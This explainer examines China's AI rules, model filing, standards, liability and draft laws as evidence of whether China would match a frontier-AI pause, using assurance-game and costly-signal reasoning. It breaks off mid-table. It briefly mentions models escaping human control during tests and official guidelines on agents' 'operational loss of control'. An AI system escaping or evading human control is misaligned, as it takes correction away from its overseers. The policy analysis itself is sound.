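# Chinese AI safety regulation and research as evidence on whether China would match a pause

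## What would show that China would match a pause by others?

China regulates generative artificial intelligence, which produces text, images and computer code, through binding rules, compulsory filings and national standards. Chinese universities and laboratories also study how the most capable AI models could cause a catastrophe. Foreign governments and researchers read this record both for its own sake and as evidence of whether China would stop building more powerful models if the United States did so for a time.

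A common objection to slowing AI down is that a government that restrains its own companies may hand the lead to a foreign rival. One answer is Plan A, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses it as a test case. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, halt frontier development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Each side declares its computing power, and inspectors count chips and audit data centres. The plan works only if Beijing would sign the agreement and keep to it even when cheating looked attractive.

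### Terms and institutions

A pause is an agreed halt or cap, for a set time, on developing AI models above a stated level of capability or training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model). Chinese companies that fall behind because they cannot buy enough chips are not pausing, because they have not agreed to a halt or cap.

Reciprocity here means that one state restrains itself on condition that others do the same. Scholars of international relations often use the word more broadly. *Reciprocity in International Relations* (Crescenzi, Best and Kwon, 2010), for example, describes it as responding in kind, which includes retaliation. Verification is how each party to an agreement checks that the others are keeping it.

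Frontier risk is the danger of very large-scale harm from the most capable AI models. The harm could come from misuse, such as cyberattacks or the making of biological or chemical weapons, or from loss of control, where AI systems act against human intent and people cannot reliably correct or stop them.

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. A Chinese document on AI *anquan* may deal with models that escape human control, leaked personal data, hackers or forbidden political content, and often with several of these at once. Anyone who counts mentions of "AI safety" in translated documents will therefore overestimate how much of the text concerns frontier risk.

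Several bodies share the work.

| Body | Role |
|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Lead regulator of online content, data and generative AI |
| TC260 | National standards committee for cybersecurity; works under the CAC's guidance and writes most AI safety standards |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Runs industrial policy for telecoms, electronics and software |
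| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | MIIT's think tank; evaluates AI models and houses an industry alliance that issues voluntary safety commitments |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Steers national research programmes and research ethics |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Plans the economy and guides large investments |
| Ministry of State Security | Civilian intelligence and counter-intelligence service |
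| China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) | Network of institutions that represents China among national AI safety institutes |

A promise to halt frontier development would have to come from the Communist Party leadership, which stands above all of them.

### Why rules at home are indirect evidence

A Chinese rule on chatbots binds Chinese companies whatever Washington does. Reciprocity is a conditional promise, and an unconditional act does not test it.

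The motives behind China's AI rules also make them harder to use as evidence that it would match a pause. In ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, a round of expert comments from June 2026, one contributor observes that China has issued dozens of binding and non-binding documents on generative AI, and sees them as an extension of how China already governed the internet, with a focus on controlling information and regulating the market. They mostly do not anticipate what the technology will do in the medium to long term. A government could sincerely adopt all of these rules and still race to develop AI.

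Indirect evidence can still be useful. Between 1985 and 1987, Mikhail Gorbachev released dissidents from internal exile and loosened emigration restrictions for persecuted Soviet Jews. Western trust in Soviet intentions rose, although neither step removed any missiles. Domestic choices like these are informative when the preference behind them tends to go together with a preference about foreign policy. They are also fairly safe, because a rival can do little to exploit them, so even a very suspicious state can make the first move.

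A Chinese rule is therefore better evidence that China would match a pause when the motive for the rule is closer to the motive for a pause. An order to shelve a profitable model because it might help someone build a pathogen would be stronger evidence than an order to delete political content, which is of almost no use to an American negotiator trying to predict China's response.

### Four tests

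The first test is whether the Chinese state recognises frontier risk as a danger to China, since a state that regards loss of control as science fiction has little reason to make sacrifices to prevent it. Documents alone are not enough to show this. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, CnAISDA's founding document proposes early-warning thresholds for when an AI system might bring "catastrophic or existential risks to humans", which is about as explicit as official language gets. Yet in 2025 the same body had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese. An NDRC official had publicly confirmed that the government backed it, which is some evidence of recognition, but weaker evidence than funding would be.

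Capacity is Beijing's ability to bind its own developers. Even a sincere government could fail at this if a company, a provincial authority or a military laboratory quietly trained a large model. China's filing system suggests that the government has considerable reach, but being able to keep a product off the market doesn't mean it can stop a training run inside a data centre.

The test of observability is whether outsiders could see that China was complying with a pause. A state can comply fully and still fail this test. If the CAC knew of every large training run in the country but no foreigner could confirm what it knew, other countries would still have to take China's word.

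The hardest test is whether China would be willing to give something up, and this is also where the evidence is thinnest. Supporting global governance in a speech requires little sacrifice, unlike forgoing a model, admitting inspectors or accepting a cap that a rival might secretly break. China may also be willing because a pause happens to suit it, but that willingness should still count, since interests usually last longer than goodwill.

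China would need to pass all four tests. If an observer gave it an 80% chance of passing each one and treated the tests as independent, which they are not quite, its chance of passing all four would be about 41%.

### When pausing is the better bet

Even a state that passes the tests of perception and capacity might race out of fear. The standard account is Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). The security dilemma is that steps that make one state safer tend to make others less safe, so states arm even when none of them wants to attack. Jervis illustrates the fear of being let down with Rousseau's stag hunt. Hunters who work together catch a stag, which they all prefer to rabbit, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. A hunter who doubts the others will therefore chase a rabbit too.

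Game theorists call this an assurance game. In the example below, two states each choose whether to pause or race. The payoffs only illustrate how each state ranks the outcomes.

| | The other pauses | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| This state pauses | 3 | 0 |
| This state races | 2 | 1 |

Let *p* be the chance that the other side pauses. Pausing is worth 3*p* on average, because it yields 3 with probability *p* and nothing otherwise. Racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*. Pausing does at least as well as racing when 3*p* ≥ 1 + *p*, or *p* ≥ 1/2.

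Both states can therefore want a mutual pause and still end up racing, because each does best by doing what it expects the other to do. Gan finds the same in a much more detailed model of an AI agreement, where mutual racing remains a stable outcome even when cooperation is also possible.

Governments sometimes fail to notice that the better outcome exists. Jervis reproduces a 1903 British army memorandum on rival railways near the Persian–Afghan border, which recommended that Britain build. It covered the cases in which only Britain built, only Russia built and both built, but not the case in which neither did.

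The threshold of 1/2 depends on the payoffs, above all on the payoff from pausing alone. If that payoff falls from 0 to −3, which is close to ruin, a state needs to be 80% sure that the other side will pause. If it rises to 0.5, one chance in three is enough. Jervis regards the fear of exploitation as the strongest force in the dilemma, and compares Britain with Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain was protected by the sea and could wait until an aggressor's intentions were clear, but Austria had strong neighbours and would already be in grave danger by the time it was certain of a threat. Likewise, a country that could recover quickly from a broken AI agreement can sign one on weaker evidence that the other side will comply.

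### What a signal is worth

The necessary confidence could come from China's actions. Suppose an American observer puts the chance that China is sincere at 0.30. "Sincere" means that China has the payoffs in the table and would pause if it trusted the other side; an insincere China would race regardless. China then takes an action that a sincere state would take with probability 0.6 and an insincere state with probability 0.2, so the action is three times as likely to come from a sincere state.

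Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, gives the new probability of sincerity. Out of 100 imagined cases, 30 are sincere, and 18 of those send the signal. The other 70 are insincere, and 14 of those send it too. So 18 of the 32 cases with a signal are sincere, and seeing the signal raises the probability of sincerity from 0.30 to 0.56, which is above 1/2. If there is no signal, the probability falls to 0.18, because only 12 of the other 68 cases are sincere.

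If the act is instead a speech in favour of restraint that requires no sacrifice, sincere and insincere states are equally likely to give it, and the belief stays at 0.30. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) recounts a related argument about promises by the game theorist Robert Aumann. He conjectured that in a variant of the stag hunt, an agreement to cooperate conveys no information about what the players will do. The payoffs above show why. A state that intends to race earns 2 if the other pauses and 1 if it does not, so it too will urge a pause. The economists Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin suspected that talk would help players cooperate anyway. They may well be right about friendly players with little at stake, but that would be a poor assumption on which to base an agreement between superpowers.

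When a sincere state is more likely than an insincere one to take an action, the reason is usually that the action requires a sacrifice or risk. Political scientists call such actions costly signals. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) writes that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of mutual cooperation. A sacrifice is therefore evidence of sincerity only if an insincere state would rather avoid making it.

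Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, distinguishes four ways of incurring the cost, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied them to AI in October 2023:

- Tying hands means making a public commitment that is expensive to break, such as a pledge to test models.
- Sunk costs fall at the outset whatever happens next; licensing and registration requirements for AI algorithms are among CSET's examples.
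- Installment costs fall later and over time, as with sustained verification or accounting for the AI chips in data centres.
- Reducible costs fall at the outset, but the state can win them back through its later conduct. CSET puts investment in more interpretable models here.

In Quek's experiments each mechanism could improve credibility when the costs were high. Only reducible costs did so when they were low.

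China has made companies register algorithms for years. This closely resembles the registration that CSET describes as a costly signal, but it is weak evidence that China would match a pause. A state that wants a registry to police online content will build one whether or not it would ever stop training large models, so an insincere state is nearly as likely to have one as a sincere state. Two independent signals of the strength in the example would raise the belief from 0.30 to 0.79, but rules that share a motive are closer to one signal repeated, so even twenty more of them would add little.

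Voluntary pledges do concern the right subject, but someone has to penalize companies for breaking them. AI Frontiers reports that 17 Chinese companies signed safety commitments through CAICT's industry alliance in December 2024. DeepSeek, one of the best known, was missing when the commitments reappeared in slightly expanded form in 2025. None of the Chinese companies that had signed similar commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit had fulfilled them. Compliance was also patchy elsewhere in the world, so this is weak evidence of bad faith particular to China and better evidence that nobody was penalizing violations.

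AI also makes costly signals less reliable in general, as *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explains. The paper is about how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival, but the difficulties apply to any leading power. If the prize is large enough, an aggressive state will accept almost any sacrifice today to look peaceful, then break its word once it is dominant. Intentions can also change, because leaders change and because power changes the people who hold it. The figure of 0.56 therefore describes the present leadership in present circumstances, and a pause of several years would have to survive changes in both.

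The calculation so far also leaves out China's doubts about the United States. A sincere China will pause only if it trusts the United States to do the same. If there is a 56% chance that China is sincere, the chance that it actually pauses reaches 50% only if a sincere China would be at least 89% likely to go ahead. Any estimate of what China would do therefore depends partly on how the United States behaves.

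States are bad at seeing this. Jervis quotes Secretary of State Dean Acheson telling the Senate in 1949 that any nation that thought the NATO treaty was aimed at it should remember that the guilty flee when no man pursues. A government that is sure its own intentions are obvious will take the other side's alarm as proof of guilt. Jervis warns equally clearly of the opposite mistake. British leaders in the 1930s, mindful of how the First World War had begun, treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances.

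### When trust is not enough

Everything above assumes that a state would rather pause together than race alone. If a lead in AI instead looks more valuable than shared safety, racing while the other side pauses might be worth 4 instead of 2. Pausing would still be worth 3*p*, but racing would be worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*. Racing would then be worth 1 more than pausing for any value of *p*, so a state would race even if it were certain that its rival would pause.

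This is the prisoner's dilemma. Reassurance no longer helps, so evidence of sincerity matters less than evidence of capacity and observability. Whether the true payoff is nearer 2 or nearer 4 is probably the central disagreement about a pause. The answer depends partly on perception, because a government that expects an unrestrained race to end in loss of control will see less to gain from winning it.

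Enforcement can remove the extra reward for cheating. Suppose a state that cheats has an even chance of being caught, and the penalty if caught is 4. The expected penalty is 2, so the reward for racing alone drops from 4 back to 2 and the threshold returns to 1/2. But no world government exists to impose the penalty, and Keohane (1986) writes in *Reciprocity in international relations* that cooperation among states must be consistent with sovereignty and self-help. In practice, the penalty is limited to what the injured state can impose itself, most obviously by ending its own pause.

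That threat can be enough if the parties expect to go on dealing with each other. *The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod, 1984) describes a tournament in which computer programs submitted by game theorists played repeated prisoner's dilemmas. The simplest program, Tit for Tat, won by cooperating on the first move and then copying the other player's last move. Axelrod found the same pattern in the trenches of the First World War, where small units that faced each other for long periods held their fire as long as the enemy did, against orders and with no affection on either side. On this view, cooperation depends more on a lasting relationship than on trust.

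Axelrod argues that an arms control agreement can be stable only if the parties can detect violations soon enough. With the payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, suppose each month counts for 90% as much as the month before, and that discovery ends the pause for good. A party that cheats then gets 4 a month until discovery and 1 a month afterwards, while one that complies gets 3 a month throughout. Cheating comes out slightly worse than compliance if discovery takes ten months, but better if it takes eleven. Jervis adds that inspection helps by giving warning, and that breaking one large bargain into a series of small ones limits what either side can lose at each step.

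Frontier AI may break the assumption that there will always be a next round, because if a secret advance gave one side a decisive and lasting advantage, the other could not punish it later. In Gan's model, cooperation can last only while each country gains at least as much from the pause as it spends on monitoring the other closely enough to make cheating unattractive. In the illustrative calibration, the follower starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch a leader that has halted. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so after two years a secret sprint would take less than six months, leaving the other side less time to respond. Voluntary cooperation holds until about month 19. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to about month 32, and doubling the cost rules out cooperation from the start.

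## What do China's binding AI rules require?

China has no general AI law. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* describes three layers of rules: framework legislation, administrative measures and technical standards. Most of an AI company's duties come from the administrative measures, which the CAC and other ministries have issued since 2022, one kind of product at a time.

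| Rule | In force | Whom it binds | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithm provisions | March 2022 | Online services that use algorithms to select, rank, push or generate content | Warning; in serious cases, suspension of updates and a fine of RMB 10,000–100,000 |
| Deep synthesis provisions | January 2023 | Providers of tools that generate or alter media, their technical suppliers and their users | No fine of their own; other laws apply |
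| Interim Measures for generative AI | August 2023 | Providers of generative AI services to the public in mainland China | Warning, then suspension of the service; fines only under other laws |
| Labelling measures | September 2025 | Generative AI services and the platforms that distribute content | No fine of their own; other laws apply |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | January 2026 | Network operators in general | Fines of up to RMB 10 million |
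| Companion rules | July 2026 | Providers of human-like companion services; app stores | Warning or suspension; fines of RMB 10,000–100,000, or up to 200,000 if users' life or health suffers |

The fines are small partly because the State Council, China's cabinet, caps those that ministries create without a statute behind them. In 2021 it set the cap at RMB 100,000 (about $15,000), or RMB 200,000 where a violation endangers life, health or financial security and does actual harm. The companion rules allow fines up to both caps, so the low figures are poor evidence that the authorities don't care. Companies have more to fear from an order to suspend a service. Fines alone would not deter a large developer, since even the Cybersecurity Law's maximum is about 1.5% of the cost of a $100 million training run.

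### Feeds and synthetic media

The recommendation algorithm provisions cover news feeds, search rankings and the systems that assign orders to couriers. Companies must let users switch off personalised recommendations, must not charge customers unfairly different prices based on their habits, and must protect minors and gig workers. A service with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity" must also register its algorithm with the CAC.

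Later rules reuse that phrase as the test for imposing the heavier duties. The test is based on a system's reach over an audience, so a model that only a few hundred chemists use would be unlikely to meet it, even if it could help someone design a pathogen.

The deep synthesis provisions took effect in January 2023. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, they apply to algorithms that generate or alter video, voice, text or images. Providers must verify their users' identities, label content that could mislead the public, and tell anyone who edits another person's face or voice to get that person's consent.

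### How the generative AI rules softened

The CAC published a draft of the Interim Measures in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT appeared. The final text, which seven agencies issued in July, weakened nearly every demanding duty in the draft.

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Names research and development in its scope, with no exemption | Exempts research, development and use not offered to the public |
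| Training data | Providers must guarantee that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Output | Must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Forbidden output | Providers must stop it recurring within three months, for example by retraining the model | Providers must correct it, for example by retraining, with no deadline |
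| Security assessment | Every public service, before launch | Only services able to sway opinion or mobilise people |
| Fines | RMB 10,000–100,000 | None of its own |

Some of these changes removed duties that nobody could have met. A language model produces likely continuations of a text, so no provider can guarantee that all of them are true. But companies could have complied with the three-month deadline and the universal assessment, though it would have been burdensome. The final text also has new articles on promoting innovation and sharing computing power.

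The political content rules in both versions require output to reflect "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion of state power. In 2023 Beijing was willing to relax requirements on accuracy and speed of correction to strengthen the industry, but not to relax political control.

The final measures still place substantial requirements on public chatbots. Providers must use lawfully sourced training data and disclose its sources to inspectors, according to the legal directory Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026 Comparisons* (2026). They must also prevent discrimination in algorithm design and the choice of training data, as well as in the finished service, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in China*. Services that can influence public opinion must pass a filing procedure before launch.

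The softening is some evidence that China would not match a pause, since the government weakened safety duties once the burden on industry became clear. But none of those duties dealt with frontier risk, and Chinese developers were then well behind OpenAI. A government that relaxes its rules because its companies are behind might behave differently if the leading developer had agreed to stop.

### Labels, cybersecurity and companions

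The labelling measures added detail to a general duty. Mills (2026) reports in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* that services must put visible labels on AI-generated text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes, and that the labels must persist when a user downloads or exports the content. Platforms must look for implicit labels, which are embedded in a file's data, and add warnings to content they suspect is AI-generated. A mandatory national standard sets the technical details.

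The amended Cybersecurity Law is the only statute in the table, and it does the least for AI safety. Xinhua's *Draft law amendment highlights AI safety, development* (2025) described the change as adding provisions on the "safe and sound" development of AI. The new Article 20 commits the state to support AI research, data and computing power, improve ethics rules, and strengthen risk monitoring and safety oversight. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI, notes that the article is in a chapter on what the state will support and creates no binding duty for developers. The higher fines apply to breaches of the law's other provisions.

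The newest rules govern companion services, which simulate a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction. The CAC and four other agencies issued the final version on 10 April 2026. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) sets out the duties:

- Providers may not offer minors virtual partners or virtual family members, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent for any other companion service.
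- They must tell users that they are talking to an AI. Users who show signs of dependence must also get a reminder after every two hours of continuous use.
- If a user appears to be at risk of suicide, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact.
- Providers must assess safety before launch, and again at 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly active users, and report to the provincial regulator.
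- App stores must check that a service has completed its assessment and filings before they list it.

Customer service bots, work assistants, educational tools and scientific research fall outside these rules.

A December 2025 draft was tougher in places. It covered "human-like" AI more broadly and required a person to take over the conversation when a user was in serious danger, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The final version drops the takeover requirement but strengthens child protection, with separate modes for different age groups and the ban on virtual partners.

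Chinese regulators eased a requirement that would have forced every company to keep staff working around the clock, but tightened one that parents care about. Whether they would ease or tighten rules on frontier risk probably depends on how dangerous the leadership thinks that risk is.

### What the research exemption leaves out

Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. If a Chinese laboratory trained the most capable model in the world and used it only for its own research, the Interim Measures would not require it to report its training compute, test the model for dangerous capabilities or wait for permission. Laws on personal data and copyright would still apply.

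If the laboratory later turned the model into a public chatbot, the rules would also cover some aspects of how it was trained. Inspectors could ask where the data came from, but they could not enforce a limit on the model's capability, because the law sets none.

Other rules have much the same scope. Latham & Watkins thinks the rules on AI companions would probably not cover internal use or research. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* noted that the draft also excluded products for overseas users.

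The exemption is deliberate. In late 2025, a group of Chinese legal and industry experts, including the lead drafters of two model AI laws and a DeepSeek employee, described the system in *Science*. According to AI Safety in China, they argued that China helps innovation by regulating service providers while exempting research and the open-sourcing of models. They also acknowledged that misuse of open models could create "extreme risks", and suggested more caution with frontier systems.

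Applying the rules only at public release makes sense for consumer protection, because an unreleased model cannot mislead the public. It would not work for a pause, which would have to restrict training. Some of the worst dangers also arise before release. Thieves could steal the weights, the model could escape during a test, or its developer could use it to build a stronger successor.

One binding instrument applies to research. Ethics review measures from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other institutions, finalised in spring 2026, require universities, research institutes and companies to set up committees to review AI projects before they start. The draft limited this requirement to cases "where conditions permit", but the final text dropped that condition. Certain high-risk projects need a further round of expert review. Latham & Watkins describe these as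 activities that affect human behaviour, emotions or health, a category that doesn't fit a large training run well. A company can also conduct the first review of its own training run. Even so, these measures are the obvious place to add a check on frontier models, because they already require review before a project starts.

In May 2026, the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" among the security risks, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Under the guidelines, developers should be able to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. These provisions come much closer to addressing frontier risk than a labelling duty does, but they mostly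 concern agents in use rather than models in training.

Beijing can intervene in AI companies even where its AI rules have gaps. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* recounts that in spring 2026 the office that reviews foreign investment blocked a foreign takeover of Manus, a developer of general-purpose AI agents, and ordered the parties to unwind the deal. The office needed none of the AI rules described here to do so. Beijing could very likely stop a training run that it knew about, but it might not know about one, because the AI rules do not require developers to announce their training runs.

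### Enforcement in 2026

Until recently, China wrote more AI rules than it visibly enforced. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that enforcement intensified this year, driven by the labelling requirements and new sector-specific rules.

In April the CAC directed local authorities to sanction the video editor Jianying, the companion app Maoxiang and the image and video generator Jimeng AI for labelling failures. All three belong to ByteDance, one of China's largest technology companies. Mills reports warnings and orders to correct the violations, but no fines.

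Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) write in *Cybersecurity 2026* that unfiled services risk removal, especially if they have many users or generate illegal content. In the harshest case they mention, the founder of the companion service Alien Chat was criminally prosecuted over pornographic content its AI generated.

These cases are decent evidence that China can enforce its AI rules. The regulator acted against popular products from a very powerful company, and prosecutors pursued an individual. But each case concerned content that reached the public, and violations of that kind are far easier to detect than a training run.

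### Who pays when AI does harm

Civil courts can also restrain developers, but China's have done so gently. In June 2025, a user asked a chatbot about university admissions and got a wrong campus address. When challenged, the chatbot repeated the error and generated a promise to pay RMB 100,000 if the answer proved wrong. The user sued, but the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim and neither side appealed, according to Liang, a lawyer at Gowling WLG. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) reports that the court held that product liability does not apply to generative AI services.

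The Supreme People's Court made the fault-based approach national on 7 September 2026, in an opinion with 24 provisions. Under ordinary fault liability, the injured person must generally prove the defendant's fault as well as the harm. Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the court wanted to avoid excessive liability while the industry is young. Judges should consider how autonomous and transparent a system is, what risks it carries, what its makers did to prevent harm, and whether they could have foreseen it. The opinion guides courts in applying existing law and does not create new law.

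It fits the court's general attitude. The court said in its annual report to the legislature that it had respected a "margin for error" in technological innovation, Dang reported in the *South China Morning Post*.

Yablonskaya (2026) notes in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* that embodied systems, such as robots and self-driving cars, face a harsher standard. She also highlights a principle in the official commentary that matters more for frontier AI: the more autonomous a system is, the greater the duty of care on its developer and provider relative to its user. A judge in Hangzhou had described "layered liability" for robots in June, according to Li (2026) in *Chinese judge addresses legal questions as embodied AI industry booms*.

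Liability cannot substitute for a pause, because it operates after the harm and a catastrophe would exceed what any company could pay. It might help a little by giving companies a reason to keep records that an inspector could later want to see. Zhao writes that a developer who denies copyright infringement may have to produce evidence about training data, training records and how the model operates.

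### The long wait for a general law

A statute could do things that ministerial rules cannot, including setting much larger penalties. Chinese legal scholars have been drafting one for years.

In August 2023, the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences released its Model Law, available in English as DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). It proposed a "negative list" of risky AI products and services that would need a government permit. Of all the drafts, this one has the most promising mechanism for a pause, because the government could stop issuing permits.

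A group around the China University of Political Science and Law released a second draft in March 2024. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* summarises its special treatment of "critical AI". In CSET's translation, developers would have to assess and explain safety risks and set up human supervision. The next article would require the state to build more AI infrastructure and guide the supply of computing power.

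Scholars at Nanjing University added a 13-page draft "basic law" in April 2026, less than half the length of the earlier drafts. It bans some uses, such as large-scale unlawful surveillance, and leaves most details to later regulations. Its high-risk category includes systems with certain capabilities, but these are capabilities such as "social mobilization" and "large-scale dissemination". A Zhejiang University draft followed in October.

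None of these drafts has official force, and the government has wavered on whether to pass a single AI law. Earlier plans were for a standalone law, but lawmakers then turned to adapting existing ones, according to Chambers. In April 2026, two articles in state media argued that conditions were not ripe for a unified law and that it would be too rigid for a fast-changing technology. Yet the State Council had put comprehensive AI legislation on its agenda for the year, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda*.

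The official position has since become firmer. ITHome's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026) reported that in July a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission promised to speed up the AI Law and build systems for risk monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. Local governments are also writing their own AI statutes, which Liaowang's *AI立法地方探路* (2026) presents as exploratory steps toward national safety regulation.

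The fullest statement came on 3 November 2026 from Wang Ruomeng, an official at the same commission. Wang said China would speed up work on a "foundational, comprehensive" AI law, along with legislation to secure data, computing power and algorithms and to regulate important uses. China would also set safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life cycle of AI. Caixin reported the announcement in *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). The headline of Beijing Daily's *国家发展改革委：加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法，明确合规边界* (2026) adds a more commercial purpose, which is to give companies clear compliance boundaries.

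A "whole life cycle" would normally include training. If the standards cover development as well as public services, they could close part of the gap that the research exemption leaves. But they could just as well be rules about data quality and record-keeping.

Wang also called AI safety a global challenge that no company, industry or country could solve alone. Sina Finance's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对，共研安全治理标* (2026) reports a proposal for managing incidents, under which countries would develop safety standards together and coordinate on vulnerability reports, risk warnings and emergency response.

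No binding Chinese rule limits how capable a model may be or how much compute a developer may use to train it, and the November announcement didn't mention any such limit. The European Union's AI Act doesn't set one either. It uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP (arithmetic operations) to identify models that may pose systemic risk, but developers who exceed it can keep training if they take on extra duties. China's planned legislation on computing power could in principle include a cap, since a state that tracks compute can also ration it, but so far Chinese officials have talked about securing and expanding compute.

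## How does China register algorithms and AI models, and what does it learn?

A government would struggle to enforce a limit on training without knowing who was training what. The CAC and its provincial offices run three registration procedures, which are the closest China comes to having that knowledge. All three apply to services that could sway or mobilise the public, and the binding rules use the same test throughout.

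| | Algorithm filing | Model filing | Application registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical product | A news feed, search ranking or face-swapping tool | A public chatbot on a model that the company trained or modified | A tutoring app that calls another company's filed model |
| Timing | Within ten working days of launch, under the 2022 rules | Before launch | Before launch |
| Safety self-assessment | Yes | Yes | No |
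| Who approves it | CAC | Provincial office, then the CAC | Provincial office |
| Result | Filing number | Filing number | Launch number |

### Which products need which procedure

Algorithm filing is the oldest of the three. It covers recommendation and ranking systems as well as tools that generate text, images or voices. For generative tools, both the companies that run the services and the technical suppliers must file, according to an April 2026 overview by the law firm Han Kun. A company first registers itself and, once the CAC has approved the registration, can submit the algorithm and the products that use it, according to Zhong Lun's *Deciphering the AIGC Compliance Blueprint (Part II)*.

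The filing number applies to the algorithm. CAICT's *Blue Paper Report on Large Model Governance (2023)* (2023) gives the example of Baidu, which filed the algorithm behind its ERNIE model and then linked that algorithm to the chatbot's app and website.

Model filing is much harder than algorithm filing. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, interviewed Chinese lawyers about both procedures between April and June 2024. Algorithm filing was largely a formality, but for model filing, officials tested the model directly over several rounds. A chatbot company would typically complete algorithm filing first, then go through model filing.

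The model filing procedure has little basis in written law. The Interim Measures for generative AI only tell companies to assess their security and file their algorithms, as the earlier rules did. The CAC developed the tougher procedure through practice, and one lawyer told Bit Wise that formal law-making might follow. This is evidence of capacity, because the CAC can add a demanding check without waiting for a new law.

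Application registration spares companies from filing a model that someone else has already filed. According to Sabio's *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration*, an app, website or connected device that directly uses a filed model will probably need only this procedure. Whether a company needs a full filing depends roughly on whether it has changed the model. AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?* explains that writing new instructions for the model usually doesn't require one, but changing its weights (the numbers it learned in training) or merging it with another model is much more likely to.

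### How a chatbot gets its number

Suppose a company in Guangzhou has trained a chatbot and wants to offer it to the public. The Guangzhou government's guide to filing sets out the route:

1. The company contacts the provincial office of the CAC and obtains the filing form.
2. It tests the chatbot itself, writes a safety assessment report and sets up test accounts for officials.
3. It submits the report and accounts along with its user agreement, privacy policy, data-labelling rules, blocked keywords and test questions.
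4. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the chatbot. If it finds a problem, the company corrects the documents or adjusts the model and resubmits.
5. The national CAC reviews the documents again and makes its own technical assessment. A company that fails here has to file again.
6. The CAC issues a filing number and publishes it.

The company has to supply test accounts both with and without its additional content filters, so officials can compare the two. A chatbot can look harmless because a separate program blocks its worst answers, and officials who tested only the filtered version would learn little about the underlying model. Evaluators looking for dangerous capabilities would want the same kind of access.

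It is less clear what officials do with the access. No official document describes their tests, but everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected content security to be the main concern. Some lawyers said the CAC had outsourced testing to other organisations. Accounts differed on whether provincial offices tested models themselves or just forwarded the paperwork. Under the Guangzhou guide, both provincial and central officials test models, though practice may vary between provinces.

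Filing usually takes two to five months. GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reports that Beijing officials cut their average to two months by offering companies one-to-one guidance. The officials present the faster approvals as an achievement, so they evidently see filing partly as a service to industry.

Scholars disagree about whether registration amounts to licensing. Angela Zhang has written that many companies merely register their security assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thinks regulators turned registration into something closer to a licence by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan's view, at least for public chatbots. But one lawyer said a company cannot really fail, because it can adjust the model and try again, although some companies may keep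 doing this for a long time.

Licence or not, filing controls only release, so a company waiting for its number can carry on training the successor.

### What the security standard tests

The main technical basis for the assessment is GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) that took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended rather than compulsory. But the standard lists support for filing and testing among its purposes (SAMR, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025, CSET translation), so a company that ignored it would run a large risk of delaying its launch.

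Its drafters included state cybersecurity bodies and a police research institute, but also Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek. Because these companies helped write the test they take, its requirements are more likely to be workable and less likely to be severe.

The standard's Chinese text lists 31 categories of risk, in five groups.

| Group | Categories | Examples | Categories that name a frontier risk |
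|---|---|---|---|
| Content that violates core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography, harmful false information | 0 |
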